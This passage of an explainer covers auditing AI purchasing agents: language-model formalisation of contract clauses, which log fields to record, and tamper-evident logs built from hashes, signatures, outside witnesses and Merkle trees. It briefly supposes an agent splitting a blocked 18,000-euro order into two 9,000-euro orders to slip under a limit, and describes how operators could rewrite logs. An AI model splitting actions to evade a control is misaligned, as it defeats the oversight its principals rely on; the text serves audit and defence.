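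Some languages have these ideas built in. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) describes Symboleo, which has parties, roles, assets, events, obligations and powers. A power is a right to change the legal position, such as a supplier's right to suspend deliveries after a late payment. Researchers have used Symboleo for several kinds of supply-chain contract. A person converts the contract template into Symboleo by hand, and software then handles changes written in a restricted form of English. Catala, a programming language for statutes, keeps each general rule next to its exceptions. A new language is probably more than the firms need for a contract with four relevant clauses, but it would be easier to justify for a manufacturer with three hundred suppliers on one template.

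### How accurately language models translate rules

Formalising legal rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced person encodes four or five pages of law a day. A language model could do the encoding instead, but how well that works depends on the text and the model.

The best results come from tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then ran the programs on returns that accountants had prepared. After a single pass, GPT-6's program got 95 per cent of the returns entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5's program computed 89.3 per cent of the individual cells correctly but got only 52.5 per cent of the returns entirely right, because one wrong cell makes the whole return wrong. After the models corrected their programs against a separate set of worked returns,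 GPT-6's score rose to 100 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5's to 85 or 95 per cent, depending on the method of correction.

Tax forms are a favourable case because their instructions address ordinary taxpayers, go step by step and lead to a known right answer for every cell. Contracts lack these advantages. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) took clauses from real confidentiality agreements and tested whether a given statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. Models translated both texts into logic, and a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, gave the answer. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and the others scored between 42 and 60 per cent. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48 per cent.

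Much of the trouble came from assumptions that lawyers leave unstated. One clause limited the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". Most readers would conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement, but this strictly follows only if the agreement defines the purpose of disclosure. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of the examples, so some of the models' errors were on questions that people also find hard. The models are also older than GPT-6, and newer ones may do better.

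Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher, at 83 per cent, when it judged the formulas itself than when the solver judged them. Wang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of better reasoning, because models often reported conclusions that the solver did not reach from the same formulas. An auditor who uses formulas to get repeatable verdicts should let the solver judge them.

Older and broader figures are lower. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck and cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations kept their meaning. That benchmark used a language for planning problems and no legal text, and the GPT-6 result on tax forms shows that it reveals little about what current models can do with explicit rules. Scoring methods also differ. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that one earlier evaluation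 of temporal-logic translation marked plausible readings wrong if they differed from the one the expert intended.

The manufacturer needs to know whether its own formula is right, whatever the average. A translation can omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text or misstate a condition (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). A simple first check is to confirm that every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) add a second check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model translates the formula back into English and formalises that English again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Among 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, those that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed.

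Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model that misreads a word may misread it the same way twice. Running without errors is even weaker evidence. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small trial of a model from January 2024 on four legal statements, in which the researcher did not notice three of the failures until writing up the results.

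### When a formula takes sides

Better translation would not remove lawyers' deeper objection that a formula gives an answer in every case. Whoever writes it therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, questions that a court might decide differently. For example, the formula for clause A passes both of the 9,000-euro orders sent to the same supplier on one afternoon. Another drafter might add them together, get 18,000 euros and require approval. Either reading fits the words of the clause. If the manufacturer's engineer picks the first, the audit will not test the supplier's best argument, that the orders should be added together, and the claim may come out as "supported".

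In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models each formalise ten provisions of EU law, then used software to search for cases on which two versions of a provision gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. One case tested the AI Act's ban on systems that infer race from biometric data against a system sold to police forces. Four formalisations gave "prohibited" and four gave "not prohibited", because some applied the law enforcement exception to any police use and others only to lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read that exception differently.

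At least one disagreement came from a model's mistake rather than a real legal question. In a provision on unfair consumer terms, the model required two conditions where either was enough. The models also saw only the text of each article, so lawyers, who would normally consult guidelines and case law too, might disagree less. Even so, a firm that accepts the first formula a model produces may adopt a contested reading by accident.

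Rules kept in plain English have the same problem. An auditor who checks orders by hand also has to decide whether to add the two 9,000-euro orders together, and may decide differently in April than in March without anyone noticing. A formula at least makes the choice visible to someone who knows where to look. The practical response is to write the choices down, test them with lawyers and keep some questions out of the formula.

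For clause A, an entry in the list of choices might read, "'Order' means a single purchase order. We rejected the alternative of adding together all orders to the same supplier within 24 hours." The entry should name who decided and when. The date matters because an operator that chooses its reading after seeing the records can choose one that lets it pass.

Lawyers should then test the formula on concrete cases as well as read it. Hublet and colleagues examined an earlier formal version of the GDPR, parts of which legal experts had validated. One rule required a firm to be able to prove that a person had consented to the use of their data, but as written it applied only if the consent and the use happened at the same moment. Putting ONCE, which means "now or at some earlier time", in front of the consent fixed the error. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed it because nobody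 had documented what the terms meant and the notation for time was too hard to follow. The experts would probably have caught it by checking whether the formula required the firm to be able to prove consent when a customer consents on Monday and the firm uses the data on Tuesday.

Vernie and Grabmair's software produces such tests automatically, by turning the disagreements between formalisations into short stories about invented firms. For clause A, a lawyer could write most of them in an hour:

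| Test case | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| One order of exactly 10,000 euros, no approval | Complies |
| Approval for 11,000 euros, order sent for 11,400 | Violates |
| One approval for "up to 50,000 euros in March" | Violates, since the clause requires approval of each order |
| Approval by a deputy while the named manager is on leave | For the parties to agree |
| Two orders of 9,000 euros in one afternoon, no approval | For the parties to agree |

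The lawyer should fill in the second column before seeing what the formula returns, and someone other than the formula's author should prepare the cases. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) followed a similar principle with four real commercial agreements. Lawyers and other experts interpreted the agreements, and the researchers programmed that interpretation separately from the system under test, as a standard for comparison. For lawyers who want to read the formula, a model can attach a brief explanation that links each part to the words it came from, as in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026).

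The formula leaves out open terms such as "reasonable". The program can collect the forecasts and the later orders, but a named person decides whether the effort was reasonable and records the reasons.

Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and comparing several formalisations does not reveal a mistake they all share. A reading approved by the buyer's lawyers also does not bind the supplier. If the parties cannot agree on a reading before the audit, the auditor can run the check under each one. The dispute does not affect the result for that month unless the verdicts differ, as they would if the two 9,000-euro orders were the only ones without approval. In that case, the auditor reports each verdict with the reading behind it and leaves the choice to the parties or a court.

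## Choosing what to record

Once the parties have settled how to read clause A, the manufacturer can work out from the formula what its systems must record. For each term, it identifies which system has the information to determine whether the term is true. The formula for clause A contains "places(order, amount)", "approves(manager, order, amount)" and "listed(manager)". Every name in brackets becomes a field, so the record of an order needs an order number and an amount, and the record of an approval needs a manager, an order number and an amount. The order appears in both "places" and "approves", so the two systems have to use the same number for it. ONCE compares times, so each event also needs a time, and checking "listed" requires dated copies of the list of managers.

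The manufacturer has to choose what to record before the agent starts work, because information that no system recorded at the time usually cannot be recovered later.

### What one missing field does

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues prove a small theorem: a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from all the records that bear on it, however many events the log holds. This follows because deciding the rule takes every required field.

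For example, the grant log might hold the manager, the order number and the time, but not the amount approved. Clause A requires approval of both the order and the amount, so none of the 38 large orders could pass. The log would need a column for the amount, and recording another 4,000 events without it would not help.

The theorem is slightly too strong. If a complete grant log contains no approval of any kind for an order of 12,400 euros, that order breaks clause A, and the auditor can show this without knowing what amounts managers approved elsewhere. With the column missing, the auditor cannot show that a large order complied but can still prove some violations.

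Guda and colleagues warn that if the event format omits a field that a check tests, the check may pass because it had no data to examine. The omission can then go unnoticed.

### Measuring a record

Nian and colleagues describe five dimensions of auditability, each with two measures.

| Dimension | Whether the evidence exists | How good or costly it is |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions with any record | Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
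| Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage: share of a run's phases, such as approval or retry, that appear in the record | Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Policy checkability | Decidability rate: share of machine-checkable rules that the record can settle | Detection latency: time from a violation until the record is enough to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | Chain depth: average length of the chain recovered |
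| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed | Verification cost: time needed to verify the whole record |

The measures are paired because a record can score well on one and badly on the other. A log that records only that "place order" ran 38 times has perfect action coverage but almost no fidelity. A record with 90 per cent phase coverage could be missing anywhere from one step to a thousand.

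A system counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on seven of the ten measures, all except detection latency, chain depth and verification cost. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The coverage rate is also hard to measure in practice because it divides by the number of relevant actions that actually happened, which an auditor cannot get from the log under examination. It is easiest to measure in a trial run where the testers know every action in advance.

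To show that the problem is common, the same team scanned six open-source agent projects with its own tool and counted 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. This is weak evidence about audit records because the findings concern weaknesses such as tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The count may also be inflated. When the team ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

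### Recovering what nobody logged

Sometimes the log is lost, or someone copies an agent's text into a report without the log. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much an auditor could then learn from a text that several agents had written together. Each agent holds a secret key, which slightly shifts the odds of each word as the agent writes. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the scores change.

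The first experiment used dialogues among four, five or six agents, arranged as a star around one central agent, as a chain or as a tree. The method credited 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. Language models given only the text stayed below 33 per cent. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted to the task, reached 74 to 84 per cent. A statistical method with no hidden signal, which compared the text with a profile of each agent, reached 73 to 77 per cent, and the new method beat it by only 5 to 12 percentage points.

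The second experiment tested whether the agent responsible for a failure could be identified. It used transcripts of failed runs in which people had already identified that agent. Three existing diagnostic methods picked the right agent in 35 to 54 per cent of cases with the agents' names in place, but in only 0 to 4 per cent without them. The hidden signal recovered some of the lost accuracy, raising it to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, but an auditor who relied on it would still accuse the wrong agent about three times in four.

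The method also works only if every agent applied its key while writing, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. It identifies who wrote a text, so it could not help with clause A. If neither the grant log nor any other record included the amount, no later analysis could recover it.

### Records that connect events

A log with every field filled in can still leave a legal question open because it doesn't link one event to another. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes that a record can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if it classifies them in the law's categories and includes the relation on which the answer depends. That relation might be that one document derives from another, or that a permission was still valid when the agent used it.

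Janssen's main example is an information barrier, which keeps a firm's traders from learning about confidential deals. One agent is allowed to read the confidential files in the deal room, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Suppose the first opens a file at 10:02 and the second sends a note at 10:09. The access controls permit both actions, and the log records each correctly. The barrier failed only if information from the file reached the note, and the log entries don't show whether it did.

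To tell whether an agent used a confidential file in a note to a restricted recipient, an auditor needs the log to record both the classifications and which files the note drew on. If the log only marks the file as confidential and the desk that received the note as restricted, the auditor knows that these two entries deserve attention, but not whether they are connected. If it only records that the note drew on the file, the auditor doesn't know that the file was confidential.

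One way to record the connection is taint tracking, in which software tags confidential data and anything derived from it. A breach then shows up in the record of a single run. Under a stricter definition, the barrier holds only if the messages to the desk would have been the same whatever the deal room contained. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, so an ordinary record of one run is not enough.

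Tagging works only where software can follow the data. The software may lose track of it inside the model, in a summary that omits its sources, or when a person reads it on one screen and types it into another. A cautious system would tag everything the model writes after reading a confidential file, and so would flag many harmless notes.

Clause C has the same structure, with the supplier's price list in place of the deal room and outside recipients in place of the trading desk. The manufacturer has to record which documents were in the model's context and whether each recipient counts as a third party. That classification is a legal judgement and may be wrong, so the record should keep each recipient's address next to it.

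Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a well-classified record may still be false or incomplete. The claim that it is necessary is nearly true by definition, because a record that omits the decisive fact cannot supply it. The more interesting question is whether experts can fill the gaps from context, for example by recognising an address as the trading desk's.

Janssen designed a test of this in which three expert panels would judge the same cases. The first panel would see a plain action log, the second would also see a graph of what derived from what, and the third would see both the relations and the legal classifications. Panels could answer "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation, Janssen would accept that the criterion was false or trivial. Janssen had not yet recruited the panels when the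 July 2026 version appeared, and no results had appeared by early December.

### The fields for clauses A to C

The table applies all this to the supply contract. It leaves out the model's written reasoning because none of the three clauses depends on it.

| Field | What to record | Clauses | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or invoice identifier | One number, shared by the agent's log, the grant log, the supplier's records and the payment | A, B | Nobody can match an order to its approval or an invoice to its payment |
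| Amount | The figure, the currency and the VAT treatment, on both the order and the approval | A, B | It is unclear which orders needed approval, what the manager approved, or whether the buyer paid in full |
| Recipient | The full address and its category, such as supplier, model vendor or other third party | C | A permitted message looks the same as a disclosure |
| Approval reference | The grant's number, the manager and the account used | A | The only evidence may be a click that the harness logged |
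| Data source | The message as sent, and the documents and versions the model had when writing it | C | A price in the message could have come from anywhere |
| Time | When the event happened, when the system recorded it, and by which clock | A, B | The order of events, or the 30 days, is open to dispute |
| Model, instructions and tools | The exact version of each, with the model's settings | A, B, C | Nobody can set up a fair rerun |
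| Policy | The version of the clause, the formula and the list of managers, with the date each took effect | A, B, C | The auditor may apply the wrong rule |

For clause B, the manufacturer also needs the date it received each invoice and any notice of dispute.

Real deployments give some idea of which fields people forget to record, although the best account covers only one case. In the credit system that Guda and colleagues describe, the missing field was the first in the table, the number that tied each tool call to an application. To add it later, the team had to change every tool's interface to accept the number, then test and validate each tool again. Guda and colleagues conclude that a firm should decide on such fields before anyone builds the tools.

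Their worst failure concerned the last row. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but a person still had to sign off the new policy. Until then, the agent kept applying the old one and put those applicants through a check they no longer needed. Internal audit found the problem after the system's own monitoring had missed it.

The system records the identifier of each policy document it retrieves, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the version, and the time. Those fields alone would not have exposed this error, because the agent was using the latest approved version. An auditor would also have needed the date the compliance team intended the new policy to take effect, which is why the table includes effective dates. In the purchasing example, the same error could occur if a manager leaves and the agreed list is not updated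 promptly.

The finance team's auditors asked for a justification of the agent's permissions, and the table has no entry for this. They found accounts with far more permissions than any single task required. The supply contract limits only what the buyer does, so the supplier has no claim over unused permissions, but a bank's supervisor may well ask about them.

### Failed attempts, retries and clocks

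A log that records only successful actions can leave out the most important evidence, such as a blocked attempt. Suppose a check blocked an order for 18,000 euros because it exceeded a limit, and the agent then placed two orders for 9,000 euros each. An auditor would see two ordinary purchases unless the log also included the blocked order, which gives the supplier a good argument that the agent split one order to get under the limit.

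*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) sets out a reusable design for an agent's audit trail. The agent logs an entry before each action, another after it and a separate one if it fails, and every action is linked to the request that led to it. However, Yu's short code sample records the time, session and name of the action but not details such as the amount. If a developer copied it unchanged, the records would not show whether the agent had kept to clause A.

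The entry before an action cannot replace the entry after it, because permission to act does not prove that anyone acted. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a system that stores each decision to allow or refuse a tool call before it returns the answer. Shaw crashed, froze or slowed its components in 13 ways over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Every decision that a client received was in the record, but the record also contained 287 decisions that never reached a client and 4,548 that arrived after the two-second limit, when the agent's software would have given up. An auditor who counted each "allow" as a completed purchase would include purchases that never took place.

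Retries can make the log show two orders when the buyer wanted one. For example, if the connection fails after the agent sends an order for 12,400 euros, the agent may send it again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt at one action, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. The log should record every attempt with that key. If the agent changes the order between attempts, the new version needs its own key and a reference to the version it replaced.

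Accurate clocks matter most for clause A, where the approval and the order come from different systems. Suppose the agent places an order at 10:00:00 and the manager approves it at 10:00:25. If the harness's clock runs 40 seconds fast, the order is logged at 10:00:40, and the approval appears to have come first. Regular synchronisation reduces the error. If the recorded times differ by less than the remaining error, the auditor should treat the sequence as undecidable.

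It is better not to rely on clocks. If every large order has to carry the number of its grant, and nobody can guess that number in advance, then an order containing it must have come after the approval. The supplier's copy of the order would show this even if both the manufacturer's clocks were wrong. Clause B still needs dates, and the parties should agree on a time zone for them, since an invoice that arrives at 23:30 UTC on 31 March arrives on 1 April in Germany.

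### Versions and repeated runs

To let an auditor rerun the agent, the record should give the model's exact release and settings, the full text of the instructions, the description of each tool and every reply the tools sent back. The exact release matters because some vendors offer names that always point to the newest one, so the same name can mean one model in March and another in June. The auditor can feed the recorded replies to the agent, so the rerun works even if the supplier's website has changed since March.

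Even so, the second run may differ. Turning off random word selection doesn't always make a model repeatable, because a busy server may group requests differently each time. This can change the order of the arithmetic, and a tiny rounding difference is sometimes enough to change a word. If the agent then makes a call it did not make in March, the log contains no reply to that call, so the auditor has to invent one or stop the rerun.

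### What recording costs

The delay is small for most firms. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, with 99 per cent at or below 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. The system wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate it would flag about 49 of the 4,096 events in March. Nian and colleagues built the system themselves and acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case.

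Shaw found a larger slowdown with a stricter guarantee. Saving each decision securely to disk before answering took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision at low load. A single customer was limited to a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays grew too long, because each record had to wait for the one before it. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a proper server might do better. At that rate, a whole month of the purchasing agent's events would take about 70 seconds, but the limit could matter to an operator with thousands of busy agents.

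Recording too much causes different problems. A harness that logs everything it sends to the model will copy the supplier's price list into the log each time the agent consults it. Within a month, a file that engineers and perhaps an outside host can read may hold hundreds of copies of the information that clause C protects. The log will also fill up with personal data that the manufacturer may have no right to keep for long. More volume does not make the record more useful either, and Janssen predicts diminishing returns from extra logging that adds no classifications or relations.

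The manufacturer could store each version of the price list once, under restricted access, and refer to it by number in the log. Replacing prices with hashes would protect very little, because anyone could hash every plausible price and look for a match. The full outgoing messages, which an auditor needs to check clause C, also belong in the restricted store. The general log keeps the recipient, the time and the reference numbers.

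## Protecting the record against later change

Suppose the manufacturer has recorded every field its contract requires, and in June the supplier asks about the 12,400-euro order that has no grant. The log is on the manufacturer's own servers, so an engineer could change 12,400 to 9,400, which would take the order below the limit in clause A. An ordinary log file would show no trace of the edit. Cryptography can make the edit detectable, though it cannot prevent it. How well it works depends on who is trying to hide the edit and what that person controls.

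### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the supplier had received the hash of an order record in March, it could hash the record it was shown in June and compare the two hashes to check whether the record had changed.

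A hash chain stores the hash of each record in the next. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for agents, gives this rule:

```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

JCS is a standard way of writing out a record, so that two programs hash exactly the same bytes, and "hex" writes the result as 64 characters. With hashes cut to four invented characters, three purchases might look like this:

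| Event | Content | Stored hash of previous event | Hash of this event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 4471, 8,200 euros | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Order 4472, 12,400 euros | 3f9a | b20c |
| 3 | Order 4473, 6,900 euros | b20c | 71de |

When the engineer changes event 2 to 9,400 euros, its hash becomes, say, e857. Event 3 still contains the old hash, b20c, so a checking program reports a break there. But the engineer can write e857 into event 3, which changes that event's hash, and then update every later event in the same way. This takes no secret knowledge, and a laptop could do it for 4,096 events in about a second. A hash chain on its own can therefore expose accidental damage, careless edits and changes by people who can reach only part of the log, but not changes by an operator who can rewrite the whole chain.

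The end of the chain has even less protection. No later event contains the last event's hash, so editing that event doesn't break the chain, and deleting the last hundred events of a log leaves a shorter chain that passes every check. Sharif's format closes each session with a record that should give the number of events and must give one hash calculated from all the earlier ones. The operator can rewrite that record too without being detected, unless someone else already has a copy.

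### Signatures and timestamps

The program that writes the log can also add a digital signature to each record using a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A hosting firm or an engineer who can edit the storage but cannot use the private key then cannot alter a record without detection. The operator still can, because it can sign the altered version too. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) requires operators to keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware. This makes the keys hard to steal, but the hardware will sign whatever the operator's system sends it.

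Signatures are more useful to a supplier that received the records before the dispute. If the manufacturer sent a signed record of the 12,400-euro order in March, it would struggle to deny in June that it had made that record.

An attacker who takes over the logging machine may also get the key used to authenticate its entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries written before the attack that takes little computation. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. Nobody can recover the old key from its hash, so an attacker who breaks in on 20 March cannot forge the entries of 19 March. A second, trusted machine keeps the first key and can check the whole log. The method assumes that the attacker does not control this second machine, but a dishonest operator might.

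Timestamps use a clock that the operator does not control. The operator sends a record's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result as a token. The authority never sees the record. The token shows that the record existed by that time, so an engineer who alters a March record in June can get only a June token for the new version. Under EU law, a timestamp from a provider with "qualified" status is presumed to show the correct date and time.

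However, a dishonest operator could obtain two tokens on the day of the order, one for a record showing 12,400 euros and one for a record showing 9,400 euros, and later produce whichever suited it.

### Checkpoints held by an outside party

To prevent this, someone outside the firm has to follow the log as a whole. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) describes how to do that without handing over the log. At regular intervals, the operator signs a checkpoint and sends it to a witness, an outside party that keeps every checkpoint it accepts. Each checkpoint contains the number of entries in the log, a short value calculated from all of them, the same two items from the previous checkpoint, and the time.

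The witness checks that the "previous" items match the last checkpoint it accepted, and that the new log extends the old one without changing it. If either check fails, the witness must refuse to countersign and treat the failure as evidence that someone altered the log. If an operator rebuilds its chain in June, its log won't match the checkpoints from March. To keep two versions, it would have to show one to some witnesses and the other to the rest, and hope that no auditor consulted both groups.

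Mih attaches conditions to this protection. The operator has to declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing checkpoint is noticeable. A witness run by the operator counts only as a copy. A service that timestamps checkpoints without comparing them shows when each existed, but not that they belong to one continuous log. Entries written since the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than entries in an ordinary log.

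The interval between checkpoints matters a great deal for clause A. If the manufacturer sends a checkpoint every midnight, the agent places the order at 10:00 and a manager approves it at 15:00, an engineer has until midnight to move the approval ahead of the order and give it a time of 09:55. A shorter interval leaves less time for this. Better still, the authorisation system could send a checkpoint as soon as the manager approves, and the harness could hold the order until the witness confirms the checkpoint. With 38 large orders a month, the extra work is small.

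The supplier would make a good witness in a dispute over its own contract, because it has a strong reason to keep the checkpoints and cannot forge the manufacturer's signature on them. It would learn how fast the log grows, but not other suppliers' prices. A regulator that suspected both firms of hiding something would want a more independent witness. Even with such a witness, an intact log may contain false records or lack true ones, as Mih points out.

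### Merkle trees

In a simple chain, connecting one order to the final hash requires every later record, and most of those may concern other suppliers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The manufacturer hashes each of the 4,096 events, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 2,048. After twelve rounds of pairing, one hash remains, called the root, which the manufacturer puts in the checkpoint. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the method with four records. A change to any record changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

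To prove that order 4472 is in the log, the manufacturer gives the supplier the record and twelve "sibling" hashes, one for each level of the tree. The supplier hashes the record, joins the result to the first sibling and hashes again, then repeats this with the other eleven. The final result should equal the root in the March checkpoint. At 32 bytes each, the twelve sibling hashes take up 384 bytes, and those for a log of about a million events would take up 640.

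This inclusion proof can leak a little information. The first sibling is the hash of a neighbouring event, perhaps a competitor's order, and a hashed price is easy to guess. Adding a long random number to each event before hashing makes guessing impractical.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the witness holds a checkpoint for the first 3,000 events and now receives one for all 4,096. The first 3,000 divide into seven blocks, of 2,048, 512, 256, 128, 32, 16 and 8 events, each with its own root. The 1,096 new events fill three more, of 8, 64 and 1,024. The manufacturer sends the ten block roots, 320 bytes in all. The witness combines the first seven, which should give the old root, and then all ten, which should give the new one. If someone had changed event 2 between the two checkpoints, the root of the first block would be different, and no set of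 ten hashes would give both results. The witness never sees the events. Mih uses a variant of the tree whose checkpoints contain the block roots.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, developed such a tree for logs kept by an untrusted party. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. The method was already fast enough for the purchasing agent. They reported a speed of more than 1,750 events a second, so a month of the agent's events would take under three seconds.

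The largest use so far is certificate transparency, which protects web browsing. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a site belongs to, for example, a particular bank, and a wrongly issued certificate lets an impostor pose as the bank. As Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, public logs let the bank find a bad certificate but do not stop anyone issuing one. This works because the bank has a reason to check the logs. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* discusses checks on the entries themselves as well as proofs of inclusion and consistency. Nobody outside the manufacturer reads a private purchasing log, so the audits agreed in the contract have to include checks on its entries.

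### Proposed log formats for agents

Most proposals for applying these methods to agents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes technical standards for the internet. A draft is not binding, can change at any time, and expires within six months.

Several of them build on a finished standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), known as SCITT. Under SCITT, a transparency service checks a signed statement against its admission rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The standard's examples cover only software supply chains, such as statements about a program's components, but other signed statements fit the same structure.

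Emirdag applies SCITT to agents. The operator signs one record for each "material" action, such as making a payment or forming a contract, and an independent custodian keeps the chain of records. The custodian rejects a record if its sequence number is wrong or its stated capture time is more than five minutes before submission. The operator could still backdate the action, but the record would show the gap between the action time and the capture time. Emirdag concedes that an operator and custodian acting together could fabricate or suppress evidence.

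The three drafts differ mainly in what an outside party receives:

| Draft | What leaves the operator | What the manufacturer would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif, Agent Audit Trail | Nothing by default; optionally a hash for timestamping | An outside witness, and a separate store for the orders themselves |
| Emirdag, SCITT profile | Every signed record, with sensitive fields redacted | A contract with a custodian, and a separate store for the originals |
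| Mih, Checkpointed Local Log | Checkpoints only | A record format, and reliable storage, since the witness has no copies |

For the purchasing agent, a sensible combination would be to register the large orders individually and cover everything else with checkpoints.

Sharif's format has a particular problem with clause A because, to protect privacy, it stores a hash of each tool call's details instead of the details themselves. The log would therefore not show the amount of an order, and an auditor would have to find the original details elsewhere and check them against the hash. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead provides fields for the full inputs and outputs of each tool. The adopted text of Article 12(2) of the AI Act does not require logs to follow recognised standards, although Sharif states that it does.

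None of these formats has won general support. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents, many of them for agent records. The working group had adopted none of these. Emirdag and Mih had both issued new versions in October, and a competing format, Open Action Record, appeared on 18 November. The group had adopted a draft on tree proofs of the kind Mih's log uses, so that part of the design may be the first to become stable. Sharif submitted the Agent Audit Trail as an individual, outside any IETF group. Two firms that want to use a draft should attach a copy of the exact version to their contract, which would make it binding between them.

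Sharif and Emirdag both use a type of signature that a large quantum computer could break. Emirdag plans to add an alternative in a later version. If such a computer became available while the March records still mattered, someone could use it to forge the manufacturer's old signatures, but the forged records would not match the hashes in checkpoints that witnesses already held.

### Trusted hardware and proofs about the model

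Chains and checkpoints protect a record only once it exists, so an operator that controls the harness can still change the model's reply before it is logged. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of agents, since whoever runs the machine can override, impersonate or selectively disclose an agent's output.

One defence is to run the harness in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change the program inside. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key certified by the chip's maker. The program then creates a new key pair inside the environment and signs the log with the private key, and the processor signs the public key. An auditor can use these signatures to check that a known version of the harness wrote the records. A draft by Birkholz (2024) described a log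 whose entries carry evidence that only such an environment wrote them. That draft expired, but a later one on receipts for the same type of log had reached the IETF's final review by November 2026.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced throughput by only 4 to 8 per cent. The security of protected hardware is less certain. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than 1,000 dollars, placed between processor and memory, to extract the signing keys of Intel's protected environments. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an operator has if it owns the server. The manufacturer would therefore do better to rent protected hardware from a cloud firm with no interest in the contract. Even secure hardware does not stop an operator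 from feeding the program false documents or cutting its connection.

If the model runs on a vendor's servers, an outside notary can take part in the encrypted connection and certify what the vendor's server sent. *VET Your Agent* found that a call with such a "web proof" typically took less than three times as long as a direct call. The proof shows that the vendor's server sent the reply, but not which model wrote it.

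A cryptographic proof can also show that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. The vendor publishes a value that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them, then generates a proof for each output. The auditor can check a proof far faster than the vendor can make it. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, *zkGPT* cut the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under half a minute. At 15 minutes each, proofs for one model output per large order would take nine and a half hours a month, and an agent usually produces many outputs before it places an order. The strongest models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and only their vendors could produce the proofs.

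Proving which model placed an order would not be worth the money for the supply contract, because compliance with Clause A depends only on whether a manager approved the order. Such proofs make more sense when the obligation is to use a particular model, for example if a lender promises a regulator that it will use only a version that passed a discrimination test.

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

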